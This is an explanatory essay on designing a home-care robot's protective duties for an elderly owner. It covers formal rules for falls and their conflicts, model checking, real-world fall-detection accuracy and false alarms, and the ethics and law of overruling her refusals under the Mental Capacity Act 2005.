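*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to refused medicine. It distinguishes critical medicine, such as insulin, from non-critical medicine, such as a vitamin tablet. If the user refuses non-critical medicine, the robot doesn't give it, but tells a human supervisor after a set number of refusals. Townsend and colleagues advise against always ranking harm prevention above autonomy, because the harm may be trivial and the intrusion serious.

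Earlier work translated the word "unless" into logic as a plain "or". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that this creates inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. The paper instead rewrites the rules as a chain of "if" and "else if", as a programmer would.

### Finding faults in the rules

A set of sensible rules can still fail as a whole. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, demonstrate this with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps to cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Three of its rules were:

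| When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy: remind them later |
| The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not agree: do not call for 4 minutes |

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off. The fire rule requires a call within two minutes, while the fall rule still forbids one. The rules conflict, meaning no robot could always obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time for the fire call. That removes the conflict, but on its own it would let the robot wait up to a minute before reporting a fire. Giving the fire rule priority is better, and the paper's description of the robot in operation includes this priority.

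The fall rule had a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the robot would never call for help when the person needed it most. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. To follow it, the robot must also be able to ask whether the person is okay and detect whether they reply.

Software found both faults. One tool compares the rules in pairs, looking for conflicts and for redundancy, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. Another, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses the whole set and can also find rules that fail to prevent behaviour the group wants to rule out, and rules that block something the robot has to do, as the ban on calling did. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rules into a form that standard logic solvers can process.

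The tools can't choose the repair, and people have found them hard to use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a trial of the tool's first version with a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and two engineers. The participants found writing the rules difficult and slow, partly because the tool didn't flag typing errors or undefined events. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help experts understand and resolve conflicts. This could help a family take part, as long as they rerun the formal check after every change the model suggests.

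### Five rules for a fall

The same method gives the following rules for the owner. The times are illustrative.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | She is on the floor | Ask whether she is all right within 15 seconds | |
| Call | She is on the floor | Phone her family or the emergency service within 2 minutes | She answers and declines help: ask again within 5 minutes |
| Recheck | The robot has asked again | Phone within 1 minute | She answers and declines help: ask again within 5 minutes. She is up: the rule ends |
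| Keep clear | She is on the floor | Do not approach within 1 m of her | She is up: the rule ends |
| Phone | She asks for the telephone | Bring it to her within 1 minute | |

The Recheck rule fills a gap in ALMI's repaired rule, which requires nothing more once the person has refused help. The owner may say she is fine and lose consciousness moments later. With the Recheck rule, the robot would ask again within five minutes, get no answer, and phone within another minute, so the delay could reach six minutes. Her family could choose a shorter interval, but then the robot would interrupt her more often when she was just sitting on the floor playing with the cat. Declining help only cancels the robot's duty to call, so these rules leave open the ethical question of whether it may ever phone against her wishes.

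The Keep clear rule exists because she might pull the robot over if she grabbed it to get up. The Phone rule is just as reasonable, but if she is on the floor and asks for the telephone, the robot can't bring it to her without approaching her, so after a minute it has broken one rule or the other. A checking tool would report this sequence of events as a conflict.

The family could let the robot approach her when she asks for the telephone, but then a 30 kg machine would come within reach just when she was most likely to pull on it. It is safer to add an exception to the Phone rule:

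*When she asks for the telephone, bring it to her within 1 minute, unless she is on the floor, in which case call the person she names over the robot's loudspeaker within 1 minute.*

Now the robot can obey both rules. The repair works only if she can hear the robot's loudspeaker from the floor without her hearing aid, so the manufacturer has to add this to the robot's list of required capabilities.

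### What a model checker proves

Rules that fit together are useful only if the robot obeys them. To check this, an engineer first translates them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The Call rule becomes

G (floor → F≤₁₂₀ (call ∨ declined)).

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", F≤₁₂₀ means "at some moment within the next 120 seconds", and ∨ means "or". In words, whenever she is on the floor, within two minutes either the robot phones for help or she answers it and declines help.

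The notation makes omissions easier to see. For example, a robot that phoned its owner's family every minute would satisfy the formula, so the engineer needs another formula that forbids calls without a reason.

The engineer then describes the robot and its surroundings as a model with a limited number of states, as *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains. A small model might have five activities for the robot (waiting, doing chores, charging, asking and phoning), four conditions for the owner (up, silent on the floor, asking for help, and declining it), a connection that works or doesn't, and a clock that counts to 120 seconds in steps of ten. That makes

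5 × 4 × 2 × 13 = 520 combinations.

A model checker is a program that explores every sequence of events the model allows. It either proves that the model always satisfies the formula or outputs a sequence that breaks it, called a counterexample. In this model, it would soon find one in which the owner falls while the connection is down and the robot can't phone anyone. The engineer must then add a working connection to the conditions, as the rewritten promise about falls did, or give the robot another way to raise the alarm.

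Calinescu and colleagues give a less obvious counterexample. In one design for ALMI, the engineers had accidentally let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot kept fetching for three minutes and called for help after five, missing the four-minute limit. Testers might have missed this if every test fall had happened while the robot was idle.

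The proof covers only the model. If the camera mistakes the owner for a heap of laundry after she falls, "floor" never becomes true, and the formula still holds because it requires a response only when "floor" is true. Most failures in a well-checked robot would therefore probably come from detection, broken parts or the telephone network. The 59 staged falls are still necessary because they test the parts that are assumed to work in the model.

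Researchers have used model checking on home robots for over a decade. Dixon, Webster and colleagues applied it to a Care-O-bot in the Robot House, a laboratory furnished as a home. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) includes their work. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that most formal work on robots concentrates on the machine and its internal structure. For a protective duty, the model also has to include what the person might do. Statistical model checking can help because it simulates many random runs and estimates how often a rule holds when people behave unpredictably.

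The program that runs on the robot can also differ from the model. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces this difference for behaviour trees, a common way of organising a robot's actions into branches. Its tool turns a tree into a formal model that engineers can check in advance and then run on the robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers another safeguard, enforcing the rules while the robot operates. In ALMI, this enforcement is separate from the robot's main control software, so engineers can change a rule without completely retraining the robot.

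### Formal rules, written lists and learned preferences

A manufacturer could also give the robot a list of rules in ordinary language, like the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues tested on the ASIMOV benchmark, or train it on examples of what people prefer. These methods are easier to apply to unforeseen situations, but the manufacturer can't check the robot's behavior nearly as rigorously.

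| Method | What someone can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | Whether the rules conflict, and whether a model of the robot always meets them | Dangers that nobody listed, and wrong sensor readings |
| Rules in ordinary language | Whether the family agrees with them, and how often the robot's answers match people's in tests | Conflicts between vague rules, and cases where the robot misreads or ignores a rule |
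| Learned preferences | How often the robot predicts people's choices in new examples | The reasons for a choice, and emergencies that are rare in the data |

A rule such as "respect her wishes but keep her safe" is easy to agree with and covers almost every situation, but it leaves the robot to decide which matters more each time the owner's wishes conflict with her safety. To write a formal rule, the family has to decide beforehand what happens when she declines help.

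Learned preferences have a different weakness. Townsend and colleagues note that it is hard to document the reasons behind the decisions of a model like Delphi, which learned from people's moral judgements of everyday situations. If the owner had a bad fall and the robot didn't phone anyone, her family would want to know why. Her falls are also too rare for the robot to learn from, and she might want a different response each time. The robot could learn much sooner whether she prefers reminders before or after breakfast.

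For the example household, the few duties with deadlines should be formal rules, and the robot should learn only choices that can't delay help, such as how loudly to speak to her. It still needs a language model to interpret her answers, because she won't use the vocabulary of the rules. If she says "Oh, don't fuss", the model has to decide whether she has declined help. The proof takes that decision as given, so a misunderstanding could cancel a call even though the robot obeyed every rule. When her answer is unclear, the robot should treat it as no answer and phone.

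Her rules will also have to change, for example if she becomes frailer or her daughter moves away. Calinescu and colleagues say that adapting to such changes without losing the formal guarantees is an unsolved problem. A cautious approach is to keep the old rules in force until the new ones have passed the checker. Checking the five fall rules should be quick, but getting the owner, her family and someone who understands the robot to agree on the new rule will take longer.

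## Recognising danger and responding in time

The fall rules take effect only once the robot has detected that the owner is on the floor, and they don't help her if nobody answers the robot's call. A protective duty requires the robot to notice a change, interpret it as a danger, decide what to do, act, and confirm that help is coming. The table gives an illustrative probability that each step works, provided that the earlier steps have worked.

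| Link | After a fall | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sensor picks up the movement | 90% |
| Interpret | The software classifies it as a fall and not as a search under the sofa | 95% |
| Decide | The robot understands her answer, or her silence, and chooses to phone | 98% |
| Act | The call goes through within two minutes | 97% |
| Confirm | Someone answers and says they are on their way | 95% |

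Her chance of getting help is the product of the five:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Although every link works at least 90% of the time, the robot still fails her in almost one fall in four. The rewritten promise about falls covers the first four links, ending with the phone call, and allows one failure in 20, but those links together succeed only 81% of the time. Four equally reliable links would each have to work 98.7% of the time to keep that promise. Model checking mainly improves the decision, which is already the strongest link. A perfect decision would raise the overall success rate from 77% to 79%, while a sensor that noticed every fall would raise it to 86%.

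### Falls and the time on the floor

About one in four Americans aged 65 or over reports falling each year, according to *Older Adult Falls Data* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Of those who fall, 37% report an injury that needed treatment or limited their activity for at least a day. The death rate from falls rose by 21% between 2018 and 2024, and the National Safety Council's *Older Adult Falls* reports 43,020 deaths in 2024. Hip fractures are a particular worry for a woman with brittle bones, and the CDC attributes 88% of emergency visits and hospital stays for them to falls.

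A phone call for help can shorten the time the owner spends on the floor after a fall, though it can't undo a fracture. Someone who lies there for hours may develop pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia or pneumonia. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in total, and they were alone for 82% of the falls. Twenty of the 66 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once, and 12 of those 20 went into hospital because of a fall that year. Some of them probably lay there so long because they were seriously injured, so the wait did not necessarily cause the hospital stay.

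Most of these people had a call alarm. In 141 falls, a person with an alarm was alone and couldn't get up, and in 80% of them the person did not use it. In 38 of the 141 falls, the person lay on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those they never used the alarm. One woman had put her pendant on the bedside table before undressing, fell, and lay there all night until she got the attention of someone delivering a newspaper. Another was wearing hers but was afraid of being taken to hospital, a fear that will also arise when a robot offers to phone for help. Others wanted to get up by themselves, or found that the alarm didn't work after a power cut.

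The owner is younger than this group, and in an older British survey cited by Fleming and Brayne, 16% of people over 65 who fell at home had a long wait. But severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long wait about eightfold in Cambridge, and the owner already has mild memory loss. The rewritten promise relied on a pendant for the bathroom. On this evidence, a pendant is a weak fallback, and a sensor that works without her help would be much better.

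### Detection in tests and in real use

Researchers have tested most fall detectors only on people acting out falls. *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reviewed 243 studies and found only 21 that tested a system on people aged 65 or over at least partly under real conditions.

Fall detectors can perform much better in staged tests than in real use. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable device that distinguished 35 staged falls from 70 harmless actions, such as sitting down or jumping, without a mistake when worn by healthy people in their twenties. *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions* combined the results of two studies and found that wearable trackers detected about 82% of falls in real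 use. According to *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a system of wearable sensors and room beacons for people with the disease detected 92%, but it also produced 0.65 false alarms a day, or four to five a week, and its data contained only 270 seconds of falls.

*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative recent test of a camera, in a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. Ceiling cameras in residents' rooms measured depth and reduced each person to a skeleton of 18 points. Two researchers reviewed all the video and counted 74 falls, of which the system had detected 39. The team updated the software after the first four residents, and it then detected 23 of the remaining residents' 34 falls, while staff reported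 10. The updated system detected more falls than staff reported, but it still missed about a third, even though each camera was fixed to the ceiling of a single room and ran day and night. Only six residents fell, so the rate could be different for other people.

Radar suits the owner's bathroom because it doesn't take pictures. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* cites a system that was about 96% accurate on more than 700 recordings, many of them from bathrooms. In a three-month nursing home pilot cited by Khanna and colleagues, 13 residents with a radar device had one fall between them, and the device detected it. One fall is too few to show that the device is reliable, because a detector that misses half of all falls would still have a 50% chance of detecting it.

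| Sensor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable | 35 staged falls by healthy young adults | No mistakes |
| Wearables | Real use, two studies combined | 82% of falls detected |
| Wearable and room beacons | People with multiple sclerosis at home | 92% of falls detected |
| Depth camera, after update | 34 real falls in a care facility | 68% of falls detected |
| Radar | Over 700 recordings in five rooms | About 96% of recordings classified correctly |
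| Radar | Three months in a nursing home | One fall, detected |

Real falls look different from staged ones. Vlaeyen, Deschodt and colleagues (2013), in *Fall incidents unraveled*, filmed 26 falls by three frail women in residential care. The women often stepped to recover their balance or grabbed at something as they fell, and one of them usually kept shuffling about and calling for help afterwards. Software that looks for a hard impact followed by stillness could miss such a fall. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, report that detectors on phones and watches detect soft falls poorly and perform notably worse on live data than on recordings.

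None of the results from real use reaches the 95% in the rewritten promise. A robot's own camera is also often in the wrong room. The owner would do better with fixed sensors in every room, including radar in the bathroom, and a robot that responds to the sensors' alerts.

### One real alert in 28

Suppose that a better detector catches 95% of her falls and raises one false alarm a week. If *f* is the number of falls a year, *s* the share that the system detects and *a* the number of false alarms a year, the proportion of alerts that are real is

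*sf* / (*sf* + *a*).

If the owner falls twice a year, and the robot detects 95% of falls and raises one false alarm a week, about 1 alert in 28 is real (1.9 / (1.9 + 52) ≈ 0.035). Detecting every fall would raise this only to 1 in 27. Cutting false alarms to one every two months would raise it to about 1 in 4.

A larger share of the same detector's alerts are real among people who fall often. In the Japanese facility, 42% of alerts were real after the update because the residents in that phase fell about once every four days of monitoring. The camera raised roughly 1.6 false alarms a week. If it performed the same way in the owner's home, only about 1 alert in 62 would be real. Adding a second sensor could catch more falls, but it would also raise more false alarms. Together, this camera and the wearable system for multiple sclerosis would miss fewer than 3% of falls if their misses were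 independent, but they would produce about six false alarms a week, and only 1 alert in 165 would be real.

The owner's daughter would answer about 27 false alarms for every real one. At first she might drive over each time, but by the autumn she will probably finish her meeting first. When a real fall happens, the confirmation step will then fail even though the detector worked. Nurses have the same problem with bed and chair alarms, and *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports that frequent false alarms contribute to alarm fatigue. Chen and Yao warn that too many alerts also make users trust a system less and stop using it, so the owner may unplug hers.

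A robot can filter the alerts before they reach the daughter. It first asks the owner whether she is all right. Suppose this rules out 90% of false alarms, but in 5% of real falls the robot wrongly accepts a voice on the television or a confused "yes, dear" as confirmation that she is. If it is still unsure, it drives to where it can see her. Suppose this rules out 80% of the remaining false alarms and wrongly dismisses another 5% of real falls.

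| Check | False calls a year | Real calls a year | Share of calls that are real | Share of falls reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 1.9 | 1 in 28 | 95% |
| Spoken question | 5.2 | 1.8 | About 1 in 4 | 90% |
| Question, then a look | 1.0 | 1.7 | About 5 in 8 | 86% |

These numbers are assumptions, but any check that can cancel a false alarm can also cancel a real one. The spoken question is worth asking because it prevents about 47 false calls a year and causes one missed fall in a decade. Having the robot look as well prevents only four more false calls a year, causes almost as many missed falls, and doesn't work when the owner is behind a closed bathroom door. It would be better for the robot to phone regardless of what it sees and, if the owner has agreed beforehand, send her daughter a picture so the daughter can judge how quickly to come.

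### Can a robot catch her?

Preventing the impact would be better than reporting it, but there is very little time. A body that drops freely by 0.8 m takes

*t* = √(2 × 0.8 / 9.8) ≈ 0.4 seconds.

This agrees with the textbook figure of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds that Vlaeyen and colleagues set out to check. In their videos, the whole event took longer, an average of 1.9 seconds (range 1.1 to 3.8), because it included the struggle for balance before the descent.

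The robot in the earlier stopping example needed 0.5 seconds to react. If it waits until its owner is clearly falling, she will hit the floor before it moves. Even if it recognises the first wobble and has the full 1.9 seconds, it has only 1.4 seconds left to drive. At its indoor speed limit of 0.3 m/s, it covers about 40 cm in that time. Without a speed limit, accelerating at 2 m/s², it could cover about 2 m, but it would arrive at 2.8 m/s, five times the speed permitted for a knock to the chest. It would also have to distinguish a wobble that ends in a fall from the many that don't. A robot can catch her only if it is already within reach and is strong and heavy enough to hold her.

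Bolli and Asada's (2025) *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* describes a robot built at MIT that meets these conditions. It follows a person from behind with a padded arm on either side, and can take her full weight and lift her from the floor to standing. If she falls, four airbags in the arms inflate and steady her within 250 milliseconds. The base weighs 220 pounds (about 100 kg), close to the 92 kg the owner's robot would need to withstand a hard pull, yet the robot can narrow to 38 cm. According to MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand*, a person still steers it by remote control, and the airbag system in the paper cannot predict a fall. One older volunteer tried it in the laboratory for tasks such as bending, reaching and getting out of a bath. E-BAR shows that catching a falling person is mechanically possible, but not how many of the owner's falls it would stop.

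E-BAR leaves the user free to walk away. Other devices gain time by staying attached:

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRBA*, describe a robot whose arm wraps around the pelvis. Force sensors measure how much weight the person puts on it, and a sudden change locks the arm's brakes. Nine elderly patients took longer steps and walked faster with it than with a crutch and a therapist. That is evidence of better walking, which is a different thing from falls prevented.
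- Coram, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *FallGown*, made an inflatable skirt with a harness. With a wheeled frame at its base, it stopped 14 of 15 staged falls, and the exception came when a wheel fell off. Without the frame it stopped 9 of 14. A single experimenter did all the falling, by leaning over slowly. The skirt is 1.4 m wide, and with the frame on it can't squeeze through the owner's 1 m hall.
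- Wearable airbags need no robot, but *MadgwickFall-Net* gives their average deployment time as about 200 milliseconds, so a sensor must recognise the fall well before the impact. In *Development of a Wearable Sensor Platform for Fall Risk Assessment*, a detector that had worked on another team's data first missed 4 of 12 falls on new hardware, and recognised some only after the person had landed. Retraining improved it.

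In the example household, the robot should help prevent falls rather than try to catch the owner, because it weighs 30 kg and spends much of the day in another room. It can pick toys up off the floor, switch on the hall light when she gets up at night and bring her the walking frame, and it can do all of this slowly.

### Detection scores and injuries

A good detector does not necessarily make anyone safer. Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 detection systems in hospitals and care homes, where help is much closer than in a private home. More than 80% of users accepted the systems, but the systems did not consistently reduce falls or injuries. In one trial the rate of falls with injury was 44% lower with the system, and in another it was 60% higher. Neither result was statistically significant, and each was consistent with either benefit or harm.

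This isn't surprising for a system that reacts only once the person is on the floor. It should instead shorten the time she spends there. Fleming and Brayne's data point that way, since people who used their alarm almost never lay for an hour. In videos by Vlaeyen and colleagues, women who were alone lay for 11 minutes on average when they used an alarm and 28 when they didn't, although with so few falls this could be chance. The women took 70 seconds on average to raise the alarm, and staff then took eight minutes to come, so an automatic call would have saved only part of the 70 seconds. Help may take longer to reach the owner's home, for example if her daughter lives half an hour away. The robot is most useful there when nobody would otherwise have known about a fall until the next morning.

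Preventing falls through exercise has better support. Fleming and Brayne refer to good trial evidence for exercise programmes that include practice in getting up from the floor, and Khanna and colleagues found preliminary evidence that exercise programmes on a tablet reduce falls in people with dementia. A robot could remind its owner to exercise, but the manufacturer would have to show that she then does so and falls less.

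### Medicine, fire, choking and wandering

The same chain applies to the other dangers in her home, but a different link is weak in each.

With medicine, the robot has hours to respond, but the hard part is knowing what happened. A dispenser can record that the owner took out her morning pills, but not that she swallowed them. The robot can remind her, ask whether she took them, and tell her daughter about an untouched dose. It shouldn't offer a replacement dose, because she may have forgotten taking the first. A lock on the dispenser is a more dependable safeguard because it prevents a double dose without having to detect anything. To show a benefit to health, a manufacturer would have to count missed and double doses with and without the robot.

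Fire and dangerous gases leave only minutes to respond. Detecting them requires purpose-built sensors, since a camera cannot see carbon monoxide. The robot can wake an owner who sleeps through the alarm without her hearing aid, phone the fire service and tell them which room she is in. ALMI, the prototype with the conflicting fire and fall rules, already includes the call to the fire service. But a robot that listens for the household alarm depends on that alarm working. In June 2025, the US product safety regulator recalled about 50,000 combined smoke and carbon monoxide detectors because they could fail to give a warning, Columbia Gorge News reports. Fitting the robot with a second sensor of a different make would reduce this dependence. The robot should also not drive into the kitchen to investigate a smell of gas, because an ordinary electric motor or switch can ignite the gas. A valve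 that shuts off an unattended stove removes the danger at its source.

Choking is the hardest of the four. A person with a blocked airway can't answer a question, and lack of oxygen can damage the brain within minutes, so an ambulance may come too late. Someone in the room would use back blows and abdominal thrusts. A robot limited to 140 newtons of sustained force on the chest is not built for this, and stronger arms could break the owner's ribs. The robot would also have to recognise the danger from video, and the models in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests did much worse on video than on written descriptions. At present it can phone for help, unlock the front door if the lock is connected, and relay instructions to anyone present, which helps if the boy is choking and his mother is there. If the owner would otherwise eat alone, softer food and company at meals are more realistic protection.

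A cheap sensor can detect the front door opening at three in the morning, but it is harder to tell whether the owner is wandering in confusion or looking for the cat. The robot can tell her the time, ask where she is going and phone her daughter. Once she is in the street, she is outside the robot's operating conditions, and a location tracker that she wears or carries is more useful. Khanna and colleagues list wandering among the behaviours that expose people with dementia to danger, so her family should judge any measure by how quickly someone finds her and in what state, rather than by how many door openings it correctly detects.

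### When she trusts the robot too much

Protection can change how the owner behaves. Suppose she falls twice a year. The CDC estimates that about 1 fall in 10 causes an injury that restricts the person's activities or needs medical attention, and in the Cambridge study 15% of falls led to an hour or more on the floor. At those rates, she would average 0.2 such injuries and 0.3 long waits a year. A robot that gets help in time after 80% of the falls that would have led to a long wait reduces the waits to 0.06. Now suppose that, because the robot is there, she leaves her walking frame beside the bed and falls three times a year. The long waits rise only slightly, to 0.09, but the injuries rise to 0.3. The robot would still look successful on any measure that covers only what happens after a fall.

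Some of the extra risk is reasonable. Asada told MIT News that many older adults underestimate their risk and refuse aids, while others overestimate it and may stop exercising, which makes them less mobile. FallGown began with a day centre whose members stayed out of dance and tai chi classes for fear of falling. If the robot gives the owner the confidence to walk to the kitchen more often, using her frame, she may become steadier. Climbing on a chair to change a light bulb because the robot would call someone is not worth the risk, since the call would not prevent a broken hip.

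Her family can also rely on the robot too much. A daughter who used to phone every evening may stop, even though her calls were the backup for falls the robot misses. The family should keep calling, and the robot should announce when it is charging, offline or shut out of a room, so that nobody assumes it is watching. The manufacturer should count falls and injuries in many homes before and after the robot arrives, since a single household has too few falls to show a change.

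## When the owner refuses protection

Even if the robot detects a danger and responds in time, the owner can refuse its help. The fall rules let her cancel a call, but they left open whether the robot may ever phone against her wishes. Suppose she refuses three times in one winter:

- She climbs on a kitchen stool to reach a tin of cat food. The robot warns her, and she carries on climbing.
- She won't take her morning blood-pressure tablets because they make her dizzy.
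- She falls in the hall, tells the robot she is all right and forbids it to phone anyone. After her last fall, an ambulance took her to hospital, and she was there for two weeks.

In each case the robot has recognised the danger correctly, so better sensors would not determine what it should do. She may be injured if it obeys her, but overruling her would restrict her freedom to make a choice that few people would question in a woman of 40.

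### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill opposed it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not solely for the adult's own good. He made an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose.

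The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference when a choice is not really voluntary, for example because the person is confused or misinformed. It also allows interference for just long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and voluntary. If the owner is about to climb a stool with a cracked leg, delaying her until she has heard about the crack is soft paternalism. Stopping her after she has understood and still wants to climb is hard paternalism.

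Gerald Dworkin accepted some hard paternalism in his essay *Paternalism* (1972). He argued that rational people might agree beforehand to restrictions that protect them from their own weak moments, as a kind of insurance. One of his examples is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. An owner who knows how stubborn she gets after a fall might want a similar arrangement with her robot.

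In the same year, Robert Perske wrote about the "dignity of risk" of people with intellectual disabilities. He argued that carers who shield someone from every ordinary risk also deny that person respect and a normal life. The owner's cat, for example, might trip her, and a robot that considered only falls would recommend finding it a new home. But she knows about the danger and would rather keep the cat. Not every risk has this kind of value to her, and she gains nothing by using a cracked stool instead of a sound one.

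### A legal test for overruling her

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, draws a similar line. It starts from five principles:

- Everyone must assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
- Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.
- An unwise decision is not enough to show that she is unable to decide.
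- Whatever others do or decide for her when she lacks capacity must be in her best interests.
- Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to decide the matter at that time. Under the Act, she is unable to decide if she cannot do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision. The information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice. She may need to retain it only briefly. If she can remember for a few minutes what the tablets do, and weigh the dizziness against the risk of a stroke, she can refuse them, even if she later forgets the conversation.

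If she does lack capacity, the Act protects her carers from liability for the care they give, as if she had consented to it. They must first take reasonable steps to establish whether she has capacity, and must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the care is in her best interests. To decide what is in her best interests, they have to consider more than her safety, including her past and present wishes, her values, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. They remain liable for negligence.

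Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets two further conditions for restraint, which it defines as using or threatening force to make her do something she resists, or restricting her movement, whether or not she resists. A robot parked across the front door would therefore restrain her even if she went quietly back to bed. The person responsible must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The Act's official notes give pulling someone away from the road as an example, and add that carers must reduce the restraint as the danger falls. On an icy night, delaying her for a minute while her daughter talks to her on the phone might be proportionate. Keeping the door blocked once she had put on her coat and boots would be much harder to justify.

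All of this depends on what a person reasonably believes, and a robot is not legally a person. If the robot phones the owner's daughter, who listens and decides, the daughter can form that belief. If the daughter set the robot last month to block the door every night, she had no belief about what her mother would understand tonight. It is unclear whether the Act would protect her then, and a programmer who has never met the owner would be in an even weaker position. This is a strong reason to involve a human before any restraint.

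### When restraint becomes detention

Keeping the owner in her home for longer periods could go beyond restraint and deprive her of her liberty, which Section 6 doesn't cover. From 2014, under the Cheshire West judgment, people who lacked capacity to agree to their care counted as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. An owner who lacked that capacity and was watched around the clock by a robot that kept the door locked would have come close to meeting this test.

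The Supreme Court changed the definition of deprivation of liberty on 2 June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty*, 2026). *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously overruled Cheshire West. Courts must now look at the nature, purpose and effects of the restrictions, and arrangements meant to protect someone are less likely to count as a deprivation of liberty (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment*). Someone who lacks the capacity to decide about her care may also consent to it by showing that she is aware of the arrangements and content with them.

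An early case shows how much the change matters. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a man of 25 with severe learning disabilities and autism who lived under continuous supervision, with restricted access to the community. The judge found that he did not understand the arrangements well enough to consent, but that he was not deprived of his liberty, partly because the restrictions were protective.

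The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports that Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society fear fewer people will now get independent reviews and advocates. Their concern applies to home robots too. A family can program a door to stay locked every night at no extra cost, and nobody outside the family may check whether the lock is still needed. Contentment is also hard to judge, since a woman who has given up trying a locked door may look content.

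### Why a robot's guess at capacity is weak evidence

The owner may be competent to refuse a pill but not to manage a complicated investment. She may also decide well in the morning but badly at night or during an infection that makes her confused. The robot therefore can't use a diagnosis of mild memory loss or last week's test score to determine whether a particular refusal is valid.

Suppose that a program listens to her voice and estimates whether she has capacity. She lacks it in 5% of her refusals. The program recognises 90% of these, and wrongly flags 10% of the refusals she makes with capacity. These figures are invented, and probably generous. The chance that she really lacks capacity when the program says so is

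0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

About two in three alerts would therefore concern a woman who was able to decide. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone who claims that she lacks capacity to show that this is more likely than not, and an alert would put the probability at only 32%. The program would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to below 5% to reach even odds. It would also have to tell confusion from the effects of a missing hearing aid, a strong accent or a bad mood.

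The robot can do a good job of helping the owner decide. It can switch on the light, speak slowly, repeat the relevant facts and ask her to explain in her own words what she wants. If her speech has suddenly become slurred or she doesn't recognise her own kitchen, it can tell a person. A sudden change may be a sign of a stroke or a head injury, so it is a reason to get help even if it doesn't establish whether she has the capacity to decide.

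### How much weight should her choice have?

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's framework for robots in older people's homes gives autonomy priority over its five other values: safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness (summarised in Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*). On this view, the owner should not have less freedom to take risks than other adults just because they are 82.

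One reply is that an injury can destroy the autonomy that the robot is supposed to respect. If the owner breaks her hip, she may have to move into a care home, where she will make fewer choices than she does now. That loss matters, but the argument would justify too many restrictions. If one climb in a thousand ends in a fracture, a robot that forbade them all would overrule her about a thousand times to prevent one fracture. The same reasoning would justify taking away her cat and keeping her off the stairs, since either could cause a fall. She can weigh the risk herself if she knows the odds.

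Sorell and Draper also tested their ranking in focus groups with older people and carers. The participants agreed with it, except where safety was at risk. That exception covers every case in which a protective robot would have reason to overrule someone.

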